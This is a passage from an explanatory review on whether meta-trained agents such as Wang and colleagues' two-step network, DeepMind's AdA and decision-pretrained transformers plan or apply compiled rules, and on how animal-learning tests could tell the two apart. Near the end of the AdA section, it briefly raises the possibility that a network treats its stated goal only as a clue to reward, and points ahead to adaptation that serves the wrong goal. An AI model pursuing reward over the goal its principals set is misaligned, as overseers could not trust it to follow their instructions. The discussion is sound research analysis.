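The alternative comes from *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), which simulates several strategies on the two-step task. One of them, the latent-state strategy, relies on there being only one hidden condition that matters, which end state is currently the good one. The player infers this condition from where rewards turn up, then applies a fixed rule that links each condition to a first action, without ever considering where an action will lead.

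One trial of Wang and colleagues' version shows why this is hard to tell from planning. At the start of an episode, the player gives state 2 a probability of 0.5 of being the good state. The player then arrives in state 2 and gets a reward. A good state pays with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, so by Bayes' rule the belief rises to

$$b=\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1}=0.9$$

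A planner with this belief first works out what each end state is worth. State 2 pays with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and state 3 with probability 0.18. It then looks ahead from each first action:

$$Q(a_1)=0.75\times 0.82+0.25\times 0.18=0.66,\qquad Q(a_2)=0.25\times 0.82+0.75\times 0.18=0.34$$

When state 2 is probably the good one, the planner picks the first action. The latent-state player does too, because it has a rule to take the first action in that case. Neither calculation depends on how the player reached state 2. If both players reached it by a rare transition after the second action, both now switch to the first.

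| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner | Inference plus fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | tends to stay | tends to stay | tends to stay |
| Common transition, no reward | tends to switch | tends to switch | tends to switch |
| Rare transition, reward | tends to stay | tends to switch | tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | tends to switch | tends to stay | tends to stay |

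The agreement holds for every possible belief. In general, the planner's two values differ by

$$Q(a_1)-Q(a_2)=0.4\,(2b-1)$$

which is positive exactly when b is above one half, and that is also when the fixed rule selects the first action. If both players start from the same belief and always take the better action, they make the same choice after every history, and no amount of ordinary data can tell them apart.

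The player also needs only the tally used to solve the linked bandits in the previous section, with the two end states in place of the two arms. Over ten trials, the tally can take 19 values before the last choice, so a table with 19 entries holds the best possible policy. Training toward the highest reward should produce this behavior whether or not the network has learned to look ahead.

Wang and colleagues themselves cited Akam and colleagues and wrote of the fixed-rule explanation, "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates". They did not think every meta-trained network had to work this way. Earlier work had found that recurrent networks trained on random mazes can approximate dynamic programming, the method of working backward from outcomes used to fill in the bandit table. Wang and colleagues expected that varied but structured training would often produce something in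 "a grey area" between model-free and model-based control.

Akam and colleagues describe the latent-state strategy's hidden condition as a form of world model, because it captures how the rewards in the two end states are related. But the strategy doesn't predict which state will follow a chosen action. They compare the strategy to a commuter who once had to work out a route from home to work and now only checks whether it is rush hour.

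### What large datasets can and cannot separate

The fixed rule, a latent-state strategy, also gets rewarded about as often as planning. Akam and colleagues simulated a reduced version of the task in which common transitions occur 80% of the time and the two end states give rewards 80% and 20% of the time, swapping every 50 trials. A planner tuned for reward succeeded on 64.9% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 59.4%. The latent-state strategy did not differ significantly from the planner. On the original task, where the reward odds drift, planning had no advantage, with the planner succeeding on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%. Kool and colleagues found the same across a wide range of settings for the simulated players. A reward-seeking learner therefore has little reason to plan on the original task.

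Akam and colleagues separated the planner from the latent-state strategy by fitting models to simulated data, with ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each strategy. The strategy that had produced the data also explained it best, and the differences in fit were small but highly significant. In typical human studies, each person completes only about 200 trials, and they may mix strategies or follow one that nobody has modeled.

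Even this success reveals less about planning than it seems to. The simulated planner learned the value of each end state separately, so a reward in one left its estimate of the other unchanged, whereas the latent-state player lowered its estimate of one end state whenever the other gave a reward. The two also made random errors in different ways. These are differences in how the players learn the end states' values and how randomly they choose. A planner could match the latent-state player in both and still look ahead.

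Model fitting also exposes cruder imitations of planning, such as the strategy Akam and colleagues call reward-as-cue, which uses only the last trial. The player aims for the same end state again if it gave a reward, and for the other one if it didn't. This looks like planning in stay probabilities because they also compare only one trial with the next. Suppose state 2 has given a reward three times in a row and then gives none. The reward-as-cue player now aims for the other state, while a planner or a latent-state player still has good reason to aim for state 2. Analyses that include several past trials can detect this difference.

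Stay probabilities can also make a plain model-free learner look like a planner. In the reduced task, the right first action leads to either a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the wrong action. A learner that already favors the right action tends to repeat it whatever happens next, so it stays more often after the same outcomes that should make a planner stay. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a known correction, which accounts separately for the tendency to repeat correct choices, removes the false signal.

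In Wang and colleagues' version, the same calculation gives 90% and 10%, and they used the uncorrected analysis. This may explain some of the pattern they saw, but probably not all of it, because a model-free learner should also show some effect of reward alone.

Akam and colleagues think most of the human results reflect planning rather than the fixed rule, because experimenters explain the transitions in advance and people play too few trials to discover the rule. Long practice may change this. A demanding second task normally disrupts the planning pattern in people, but after much more training it no longer does, as one would expect if practice had replaced planning with inference and a fixed rule.

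### Mice, and a network that cannot look ahead

Mice in these experiments get far more practice than people do. For *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) trained 18 mice to choose left or right, with each choice usually leading to a different reward port, upper or lower. Over 181,323 trials, the mice repeated a rewarded choice after a common transition and switched after a rare one, as planning predicts. They responded less to missing rewards than either a standard planner or the latent-state strategy would. After the researchers adjusted both models for this, each matched the behavior closely, so they could not tell from the choices alone which model was right.

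The team then recorded dopamine activity, which signals how much better or worse things are going than expected. After a reward at the upper port, the dopamine response was weaker if the next trial led to the lower port. The mice had apparently taken a reward at one port as a sign that the other was less likely to give one. The latent-state strategy would produce this pattern, but a planner that learns the value of each port separately would not. The recordings are good evidence that the mice inferred a hidden condition, but weaker evidence against planning, because a planner could infer the same condition and then look ahead from it.

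Stimulating the dopamine neurons just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat it, but stimulating them when the outcome arrived had no detectable effect on the next choice. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues conclude that rewards changed the animals' next choices by giving information about the state of the world, without needing to strengthen the preceding action. A network with frozen weights has to use rewards in the same way.

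The same paper includes a network that shows the planning pattern although its design rules out planning. One part, a recurrent network, learned to predict the next observation, and a second part learned by reinforcement to choose actions from the first part's activity. With all the weights held constant, the network's stay probabilities showed the interaction between reward and transition that a planner should produce. But the recurrent part predicts the next observation only after the second part has selected an action, and the prediction is used only to adjust weights in training, so the network never compares what would follow from different actions. Wang and colleagues' network has a different design and could work differently, but its stay probabilities can no longer count as evidence that it plans.

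### Swapping the transitions

The planner and the fixed rule part ways when the route to the end states changes. Return to the player who believes with probability 0.9 that state 2 is good, and suppose that the first action now leads to state 3 three times out of four. A planner who knows about the swap gets

$$Q(a_1)=0.25\times 0.82+0.75\times 0.18=0.34,\qquad Q(a_2)=0.75\times 0.82+0.25\times 0.18=0.66$$

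and switches to the second action. The fixed rule still selects the first. If state 2 really is the good one, the planner now collects a reward on 70% of trials and the fixed-rule player on 30%, which is worse than choosing at random. More experience doesn't help the fixed-rule player. Further payouts tend to confirm that state 2 is good, which is true, and the rule keeps turning this true belief into the wrong action.

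Akam and colleagues suggest adding such reversals to the task for this reason. But a frozen network that fails this test may still be planning, because a planner has to infer the swap from the transitions it sees. If it starts out giving a swap a 1% chance, each transition that fits the swapped arrangement better than the original one triples the odds of a swap, and after five in a row it considers a swap more likely than not. If it has ruled a swap out, it will never infer one, however many surprising transitions it sees. Wang and colleagues' network never saw a swap in training, so training gave it no reason to watch for one. It might look ahead at every choice, using a map of the transitions stored in its frozen weights, and it would still fail.

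Training on swaps creates the opposite difficulty, because a network can then learn to handle them without looking ahead. There are now four hidden conditions, since either end state can be the good one and the transitions can run either way. A network can infer which condition it is in and apply a fixed rule that gives one action for each. Akam and colleagues note that this strategy is harder to learn, because the network needs to know both which end state is good and which way the transitions run to choose the right action.

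In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) used a version of the task with occasional swaps and a cue that announced them. They trained a system that combines a main network with a second one that training pushes toward simpler behavior. With carefully chosen settings, the main network showed the planning pattern and the simpler one showed the model-free pattern. Removing the main network shifted behavior away from the planning pattern. The two networks clearly played different roles, but because training included the cue and the swaps, the main network could have learned to reverse its rule whenever the cue appeared.

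The most informative case lies between these two. The network would learn in training that routes can change, perhaps in many other small environments, and then be tested on a kind of change it had not seen. Success would be evidence against a rule tied to particular states and actions, but the network could still be using a more general rule learned during training.

### The older tests

Psychologists had tests for goal-directed action long before the two-step task. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate a standard from their 1990 article on the intentionality of animal action. By that standard, an animal's action should be explained in terms of intentions only if experiments show that it depends on a belief about the action's result and a desire for that result. One test changes how much the animal wants the result, and another changes what the action brings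 about.

Outcome devaluation changes the animal's desire. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* gives a typical setup, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets the rat have as much of one food as it wants, away from the lever and the chain. When the rat can use the lever and the chain again, neither delivers anything. A goal-directed rat favors the action that used to bring the food it still wants. A rat acting from habit performs both actions about equally, because both have the same history of reward.

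Withholding the food in the final test is essential, because otherwise the rat could eat the pellets and learn that pressing the lever had become less worthwhile, which even a model-free learner can do. Having two actions also matters, because a full or discouraged rat may do less of everything.

Human versions can use instructions instead of food. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, people learned which way to tilt a vending machine for each of two items and had to answer six questions in a row correctly. The experimenters then told them that one item was worth fewer credits and let them choose without feedback. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* scores a similar test by the share of actions aimed at the outcome that is still valuable, where 1.0 is perfectly goal-directed and 0.5 is habitual.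 Participants' scores varied widely, with peaks at the goal-directed and habitual ends.

Contingency degradation leaves the value of the food alone and changes whether the action makes any difference. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure, where O is the outcome and A the action:

$$\Delta P=P(O\mid A)-P(O\mid \text{not }A)$$

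Suppose a press brings a pellet half the time and no pellets come otherwise, so ΔP is 0.5. The experimenter then adds free pellets until a pellet is equally likely with or without a press, and ΔP falls to zero. Food still follows a press as often as before, so a habit that depends only on how often this happens should not weaken, whereas an animal that presses in order to get food should stop pressing.

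An animal can fail these tests even when its behavior is goal-directed. Heyes and Dickinson describe hungry rats that had learned to work for sugar solution. Making the rats thirsty instead of hungry changes how hard they work for it only if they have previously tasted both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the rats' behavior was not goal-directed.

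They also describe a pigeon that pecked at a light because the light had always signaled food. This looked sensible until the experimenters made pecking cancel the food. The pigeon pecked, lost the food, and eventually stopped. The light then signaled food again, so the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

Heyes and Dickinson conclude from cases like this that evolution fits behavior to an animal's normal surroundings, so behavior without a goal will look rational there, and only unusual arrangements can distinguish it from goal-directed behavior. For a network, meta-training corresponds to evolution, and the task distribution corresponds to the normal surroundings.

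### Running the older tests on a frozen network

The two-step task cannot stand in for the older tests. Moskovitz and colleagues point to studies in which its planning and model-free patterns do not closely match other measures of goal-directed and habitual control. But a devaluation test would not work on Wang and colleagues' network as it stands, because the network's only outcome is reward, a single number. An experimenter would need outcomes with separate identities, such as red and blue tokens, and some way to signal to the network what each is currently worth. In animals, hunger and satiety provide this signal. A 2016 neural model, *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, includes a similar one, since the strength of its representation of a food depends on whether the simulated animal is hungry or full.

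The network also has to learn in training what the value signal means. Otherwise, like the rats that had never tasted sugar solution while thirsty, its failure would reveal little. Yet if training covers every combination of action, token and value, success may come from a compiled policy. A fair test would teach the two necessary abilities in separate training tasks. Some tasks could teach the network to find out which action brings which token while the values stay fixed, and others could change the values of visible tokens. The test would then change a token's value after the network had learned, within that episode, how to get it, so the network would have to combine two abilities it had never needed together.

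The whole test has to fit within one episode, because clearing the memory would erase what the network had learned about the actions. The experimenter should first check that the network reliably gets whichever token is worth more, much as the vending-machine study checked its participants. After the change of value, the network should receive no tokens or rewards. A meta-trained network may treat the lack of reward as evidence that the task has changed, so the first few choices, before this evidence builds up, matter most.

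A contingency degradation test requires that the network be able to do nothing and that rewards sometimes arrive without any action. In Wang and colleagues' task, every reward followed a choice, so a free reward would be outside the training distribution and the network might credit it to its last action. Training would have to include free rewards, but not the particular change from earned to free rewards that the test uses.

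Moskovitz and colleagues simulated contingency degradation with their two-network system. The longer they trained it with reward, the more slowly it gave up the action once the action no longer affected reward, as happens in animals. They explain that the simpler network gradually learns to copy the rewarded action and then constrains the main network. This learning occurs through weight changes, so the simulation doesn't show how a frozen network would respond.

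Recent studies of trained networks have adopted parts of these methods. The simulated foragers in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) explore a world with scattered patches and later return to selected ones, although nobody gave them a list of locations or a model of the world. The paper describes this behavior as goal-directed. A network without memory did much worse, so remembering the patches matters. But selective return would meet the older standard only if it also changed when a patch lost its value.

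*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* returns to the two-step task with meta-trained networks of 48 units, the same size as Wang and colleagues'. End states, rewards and actions occur at different moments, so researchers can separate their effects on the network's memory. But the transition probabilities stay fixed, so one hidden condition and a fixed rule are still enough to solve the task.

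*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* comes closer to a test of planning. In this 2026 study, nine objects form a one-way loop, and each trial offers a run along it from a given starting object. Objects with one named feature earn two points, objects without it subtract one, and another feature ends the run. The player has to work out the total before accepting or refusing the run. The task also includes revaluation trials without feedback, so the player can't learn from the result. Over the course of a trial, activity in a meta-trained network resembled brain activity in people who plan step by step. The resemblance is evidence about the computation itself, which stay probabilities can't provide, but it doesn't establish that the activity drives the choice.

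## AdA and adaptation to new tasks in a simulated 3D world

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, a network trained in a simulated 3D world. After its weights were frozen, AdA could solve many new puzzles within a few minutes, and it improved about as fast as human players. These puzzles are far too varied for a table to hold the best policy, as a table with 19 entries can for the two-step task that Wang and colleagues used. AdA was the strongest early case for the control reading, because memorized answers seem unable to explain its performance.

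### Puzzles with hidden rules

AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a walled landscape of floors, ramps and plateaus. The landscape contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and wall-shaped blocks, colored black, purple or yellow. AdA receives a first-person image of 72 by 96 pixels and can move, push objects and carry them.

Each task's goal is a statement in a small formal language, such as "hold a black cube" or "yellow sphere near purple pyramid". The network earns reward on every frame in which the statement is true. A task can also have production rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear.

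The designers can hide a whole rule, one of its objects, or the relation that triggers it. The network's input still shows that a rule exists, but the network has to experiment to find out what the rule does.

An attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then resets, with every object back in its place, but the network keeps its memory. In training, AdA had from one to six attempts at each task and could see how many remained. (Bauer and colleagues call each attempt a "trial" and the whole series an "episode", which reverses the RL² usage.)

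A program generates the tasks by working backward from a goal. It adds a chain of rules that must fire in sequence to produce the objects in the goal. Then it adds up to ten distracting objects and some dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce only distractors. A player who triggers every available rule can therefore make the goal unreachable until the next attempt.

### How DeepMind trained AdA

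The single-player version of AdA has 353 million parameters, about half of them in a transformer that serves as its memory. This memory covers the last 1,800 time steps, or about four minutes of play, just enough for six 40-second attempts.

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the network anything, so the team used a curriculum. The training program kept an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which the network predicted its own reward least accurately in the last attempt. Large errors after several attempts suggest that the network still has something to learn. The program trained the network only on archived tasks, and replaced one whenever a newly drawn task produced larger errors. The archived tasks grew more complex as the network improved, and networks trained this way did much better than networks trained on random tasks.

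The team also used distillation. For the first four billion steps, training pushed AdA's choices toward those of a teacher, a smaller network that had already learned to play. Distillation mattered most for large networks. In one comparison, a transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when both trained without a teacher, but better when both had one.

AdA does not search through possible moves before it acts, although Bauer and colleagues describe their method as model-based. Its learning algorithm, Muesli, trains a model that predicts rewards, values and actions a few steps ahead. Muesli uses this model to look one step ahead when it computes how the weights should change, but it takes actions directly from the policy network's output. In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) designed the algorithm to match MuZero without search during play, and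 it did so on 57 Atari games. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, examines a tree of possible moves before acting.

AdA therefore has no built-in search at decision time, and in Millidge's terms its designers built an amortized optimizer. If AdA plans, the transformer must have learned to do so internally. Training it to predict several steps ahead might encourage this, but showing that it plans would require evidence from inside the network.

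### One puzzle from exploration to refinement

In a puzzle called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One of two hidden rules combines the right pair of objects into a black cube, and the other destroys objects that the player needs. The landscape blocks much of the view and has drops that the player can't climb back up, so a wrong turn also wastes time.

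With one or two attempts, AdA brings different objects together and either finds the cube or reaches a dead end. Once it has found the right pair, it collects those objects more efficiently in later attempts and combines them straight away. With eight attempts, its score on the last one is close to that of a version whose weights the team trained further on the test puzzles.

Bauer and colleagues call the first stage "hypothesis-driven exploration". The description fits, but so would a fixed rule under which the agent brings untried pairs together, goes straight to a pair next time if it produced the goal object, and avoids a pair if the objects vanished and left nothing useful. This rule requires good navigation and memory, but no comparison of imagined outcomes. It would also work on many other puzzles, because the generator builds them all from the same kinds of parts. Both readings predict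 exploration, success and refinement here.

AdA's first attempts offer a slightly better clue. As in the bandit problem, exploring is worth more when more attempts remain. AdA can see how many remain, so it could in principle give up some reward early in a long series to learn more. Bauer and colleagues found that its score when it had only one attempt was almost identical to its score on the first of eight, across the whole range of test tasks.

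They suggest that extra exploration may not help in XLand, or that training discouraged it by counting the reward from every attempt and discounting later rewards. AdA also never had as many as eight attempts in training. The result doesn't rule out planning, but it gives no evidence that AdA weighs the future value of information when it decides how to explore.

### Test tasks and human players

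For the main test, the team generated 1,000 new tasks and gave AdA up to 13 attempts at each. Its score improved with more attempts on over 80% of the tasks, and the largest gain came from the second attempt. On first attempts, AdA matched a network trained only on single attempts, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at them.

AdA did not keep improving beyond 13 attempts. A network with a longer memory, trained on up to 24 attempts, kept improving in sessions of more than half an hour. A longer memory alone did not help, because training had never required the network to use it. The small bandit networks, by contrast, kept working far beyond the length of their training episodes.

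The type of memory also mattered. An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses its past into one running state, failed to adapt in XLand. Adding attention, which lets a network look up particular moments from its past, recovered most of the transformer's advantage. A running state can easily hold the four counts a bandit player needs, but a player in XLand may need to recall where a certain sphere was and what happened when it touched a certain cube.

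The comparison with people used 30 hand-designed puzzles. In one called Two Doors, the goal object is behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world, and the player has time to check only one per attempt. In another, Don't Peek, the player receives reward from the start, but looking at any object makes it disappear and stops the reward, so the best strategy is to stare at the sky.

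One hundred people took part after practicing on 23 other tasks. People would remember a puzzle from one series of attempts to the next, so each player got only one series per puzzle, consisting of one, two, three, five or eight attempts. This left about 19 results for each combination of puzzle and number of attempts. Both the people and AdA improved with more attempts, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs.

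The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Bauer and colleagues therefore also divided each group's scores by that group's own maximum, and AdA still improved on a timescale similar to the players'. This makes it easier to compare how fast the two improved, but it removes any information about which played better. People solved some puzzles that AdA could not, while AdA solved a version of Small Workstation that people did not, probably because that puzzle requires delicate handling of many objects on a high plateau.

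The comparison also covers only the inner loop of learning. AdA's 100 billion training steps amount to roughly 420 years of play at its normal speed, while the people had a short practice course and a lifetime of handling objects. AdA's human-speed adaptation therefore shows how much a prepared learner can do in a few minutes, but not that AdA and people adapt in the same way.

### Whether the number of tasks rules out retrieval

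XLand 2.0 allows more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks, but this doesn't necessarily mean that AdA works out each solution for itself instead of retrieving prepared answers.

The first half of this argument is sound if "prepared answers" means one stored policy per task. AdA's training pool held 25 billion tasks, about 70 for every parameter in the network. Its training steps allowed at most 1.3 billion attempts, so it could have trained on at most about 5% of the pool. The true share was much smaller because the curriculum repeated many tasks.

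The second half doesn't follow, because the enormous number comes from combining a few parts. The estimate uses four shapes, three colors, seven relations and at most five production rules, each of which creates at most three objects. That makes 12 kinds of object and about 1,000 possible conditions for a rule. Each rule can also create many different combinations of objects, so there are around 1.9 million possible rules and more than 10³¹ possible lists of five rules.

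A network that infers one rule at a time doesn't need to consider every list. Suppose that a hidden task ξ consists of m rules, ξ₁ to ξ_m, each with n possible versions. If the evidence C about one rule has little bearing on the others, then

$$p(\xi\mid C)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{m}p(\xi_i\mid C)$$

There are nᵐ possible tasks, but the right-hand side needs only m × n probabilities. For five rules with 1.9 million versions each, that is 9.5 million numbers instead of 10³¹. A real network could need far fewer, since only the objects in front of the agent matter. The task space is therefore too large for a network to store a whole solution for each task, but a network could still infer which shared parts make up the task and then use them through a policy compiled during training.

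The test tasks don't close this gap, because the same program generated both them and the training tasks. The team removed any game that had appeared in training, so every test task is off-distribution in the strict sense. In that sense, a coin would also be off-distribution if its exact bias had never come up in training, even though it isn't a new kind of coin. A more demanding test would require a type of action or relation that was missing from training.

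Networks trained on a larger pool of tasks still scored higher. Bauer and colleagues compared networks trained on a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games) with networks trained on a pool of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). The larger pool helped especially on the tasks where the networks did worst. The gap was wider for the larger of two network sizes, which suggests that large networks are more prone to overfit a small pool.

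A network that had learned a fully general method from the first 200 million tasks should have gained little from the rest. The improvement suggests that AdA's skill depends on how well its training covers the space of tasks. However, the larger pool had both more worlds and more games, so the comparison can't separate better navigation from better inference of hidden rules. (A later section covers controlled experiments on the number of training tasks.)

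### A puzzle that AdA could not solve

The hand-written puzzle Spacer Tool comes closer to the demanding kind of test. The player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. People could solve it, but AdA could not. Bauer and colleagues note that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand.

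A version of AdA with further training on the hand-written puzzles also failed. The team then had a human expert demonstrate the solution by controlling AdA's body for the first attempt while AdA's memory recorded what happened, but AdA still couldn't carry out the solution afterward.

Demonstrations did help with other puzzles. In one, AdA had to reach a yellow cube on the right, but it tended to go left toward a black cube, a bias it had probably acquired in training. After a single demonstration, it went to the yellow cube. It also did well after demonstrations with one or two production rules, but with three or more it tended to remember only some of them.

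AdA's training never included such demonstrations, so learning from them extends its abilities, though perhaps only modestly. The network may process a demonstration as it would a very successful first attempt of its own. A policy that repeats whatever led to reward would then benefit from the demonstration without understanding that someone was showing it what to do.

AdA's failure on Spacer Tool fits the amortized reading, but it could have other causes. Pushing one object with another may be too hard to control. Further training also failed to fix the problem, which suggests that it was not only a lack of flexible thinking during play. The people who passed the test had used tools all their lives, so the puzzle was much less off-distribution for them than for AdA.

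### A goal that arrives as an input

Wang and colleagues' network had one fixed aim, to collect reward. AdA receives its goal as six numbers, which give a relation, whether to negate it, and the shape and color of two objects. When these numbers change, the same frozen weights produce different behavior. One network can therefore serve hundreds of goals, and many combinations of goal and world that were not in its training.

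Accepting many goals makes AdA look more agent-like than a system with a single habit, but it shows only that behavior depends on the instruction, not that the network chooses actions by considering what they would achieve. An elevator also goes to whichever floor a passenger selects. A compiled policy can treat the goal as one more observation and map it, together with the history, to an action.

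AdA's design would, however, allow a proper version of the devaluation test, which was not possible with Wang and colleagues' network. AdA can obtain different kinds of objects, and its goal input specifies which one currently matters. Suppose AdA is trying to make a black cube and discovers by accident that another pair of objects makes a yellow sphere. The experimenter could then change the goal to holding a yellow sphere and reset the world without clearing AdA's memory. A network that had learned what its actions lead to and could use that knowledge for a new goal should go directly to the second pair.

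Bauer and colleagues kept the goal fixed through each series of attempts and cleared the memory afterward, so AdA never needed to use what it had learned under one goal to reach another. Passing the test anyway would be good evidence of goal-directed control, but failing might only mean that training had not rewarded AdA for remembering how to make yellow spheres.

AdA also doesn't choose its goals, and its training can't show what it is pursuing. It sees the reward from the previous step as well as the stated goal, and in training the reward always arrived when the goal was met. A network that followed the instruction and one that used it only as a clue to where reward would appear could behave identically. They would come apart only if someone stated one goal and rewarded another. (A later section looks at adaptation that serves the wrong goal.)

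### The 2021 agent and later systems

AdA grew out of an earlier DeepMind project that also gave agents their goals as inputs. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in the original XLand over five generations, each learning partly from the best agent of the previous one. The goals could be more complicated than AdA's, with several alternatives that each combined several conditions. But there were no production rules to discover, and the agents couldn't see their reward while they played. The team mainly tested the agents on new games without practice.

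In some ways, this older agent provides more striking evidence of flexibility. In one test, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that could not occur in its training worlds. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed partly on the upper floor. It then used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it to the pyramid.

The agent's prediction of future reward rose sharply when the pyramid came into view, so it seems to have recognized the opportunity. But the slab landed there by luck. Stooke and colleagues say that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may have learned to move things around when it didn't know what to do. They give a similar explanation for another test, in which the agent shuffled three cubes for most of a minute until their arrangement satisfied its goal. Trial and error may be a general "fallback" that the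 agent uses when it doesn't know the answer. Such a learned fallback can produce solutions that nobody prepared, even if the fallback itself is a compiled policy.

A third case looks more like a choice between alternatives. The agent could earn reward by putting a black pyramid either on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. It headed for the floor until it saw a yellow sphere. Its internal value estimate for the sphere option then jumped, and it took the pyramid to the sphere instead. One component of the network estimated each option's value separately, so the agent did represent more than one possible goal. But to show that these estimates caused the change of plan, the researchers would have had to alter them and see whether the agent's behavior changed.

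AdA added repeated attempts, hidden rules and a memory that could use rewards from earlier attempts. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) present it as the endpoint of a line of research that began with methods such as RL². They also group it with "memory-based Bayesian inference learners", a description close to the amortized reading. They explain that it is difficult to compare AdA with other systems because researchers use different benchmarks and measures.

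Later benchmarks have made parts of AdA's test easier to run. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses XLand-MiniGrid, which keeps XLand's goals and hidden rules but replaces the 3D world with a simple grid. *METTA* (2026) addresses the problem of test tasks that resemble training tasks too closely. Its experiments include simulated robot tasks where whole task families appear only at test time, a harder test than new combinations of familiar parts.

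DeepMind's more recent agents for 3D worlds start from a language model. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *SIMA 2*, trained a version of Gemini to play commercial video games with a keyboard and mouse. The agent takes goals in ordinary language or images and can describe its plans. It also carries out tasks in games it never played in training, and in realistic worlds another AI model generates on demand. Its goals and surroundings are much more varied than those in XLand.

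SIMA 2 is hard to compare with AdA because it draws on knowledge from a vast amount of text and images. Its training data may have included text about Minecraft, for instance, before it first acted in the game. SIMA 2 can also learn new skills in an unfamiliar world by practicing on tasks that Gemini sets and scores, but this practice trains the model further, so it isn't in-context adaptation.

Language models also adapt in context. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) let models attempt the same task several times and kept the record of earlier attempts in their context. Success on 749 software tasks rose from 5.3% to 76.4%, and the average score on six text adventure games rose from 18.5 to 45.6. Some of the improvement on software may come from repeating a repair that had already worked, since the record could include a successful attempt.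 The gains disappeared without the record, as AdA's do when its memory is empty. Training the models to act without the record as they had with it preserved 65% of the gain on software and 93% on the games.

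## Inside a transformer that finds rewards in new mazes

AdA's behavior is consistent with both agency and amortized inference, and its size makes its internal computation hard to analyze. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) studied a transformer small enough to examine layer by layer. Given a record of exploration in an unfamiliar maze, it heads for the reward, even taking shortcuts that the record doesn't contain. Fang and Rajan found that the transformer uses a different kind of computation from planning, although the shortcuts look planned.

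### Training on correct answers

The bandit networks and AdA learned from reward. Fang and Rajan's transformer learned from correct answers, using a method that Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced under the name "decision-pretrained transformer". The training program draws a task and produces a record D of someone acting in it, with the state, action, next state and reward at each step. It then picks a state s and supplies the best action there, a*. The network sees D and s, and training adjusts its weights θ to minimize

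$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log M_\theta(a^{*}\mid s,D)\right]$$

where M_θ is the probability that the network gives to an action. Rewards appear in the record, where they reveal the location of the goal, but training never maximizes them.

This method needs a solution to every training task in advance. Lee and colleagues found that solutions from policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning work almost as well as exact ones. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, used no solutions. They trained on imperfect records, gave more weight to actions that seemed better than the recorded policy's average, and got comparable results in many of their tests.

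A network that perfectly minimized the penalty would follow the blend of expert policies that Run and Ding use to describe task inference, so the amortized-inference reading describes the goal of training for these networks.

Lee and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, such a network performs posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with many steps. It explores without being trained to, because its probabilities stay spread out until the record narrows them. In one test, the network had to search a dark 10-by-10 room for a rewarding square that had never been the goal in training. Given records of random movement with an average return of 1.1, it achieved a return of 61.5.

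The proof also requires that the actions in the records depend only on what the explorer had observed. Otherwise the network could show the same self-delusion as the model in the prize-and-frog example.

### Where the theory stops

The proof assumes that the network fits its training data exactly. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, used bandits to check whether real decision-pretrained transformers have two properties that posterior sampling requires. First, only the relevant statistics should matter, so the same wins and losses in a different order should lead to the same choice probabilities. Second, a learner shouldn't be able to predict which way its own future evidence will push it, because it would then have reason to move that way already. In symbols,

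$$\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(a\mid D_{n+m})\mid D_n\right]=\pi(a\mid D_n)$$

where D_n is a record of n pulls and D_{n+m} extends it with m more that the network generates from its own predictions.

Testing the second property requires a network that predicts rewards as well as actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. The original network and both variants failed every test of the first property, and the variants failed all but two tests of the second. A redesign that made the network insensitive to order fixed only the order problem.

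Each test used 5,000 samples, so even a small departure from the theory would count as a failure. One variant still earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling when rewards followed a bell curve. Whether these networks are approximating Bayesian task inference or doing something else that earns as much reward can't be determined from their rewards.

Mathematical results don't narrow the options much either. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) proves that transformers can implement several standard algorithms, including Thompson sampling and UCB-VI, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) and *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) continue this work. Finding out which algorithm a particular network has learned requires looking inside it.

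### Two kinds of maze

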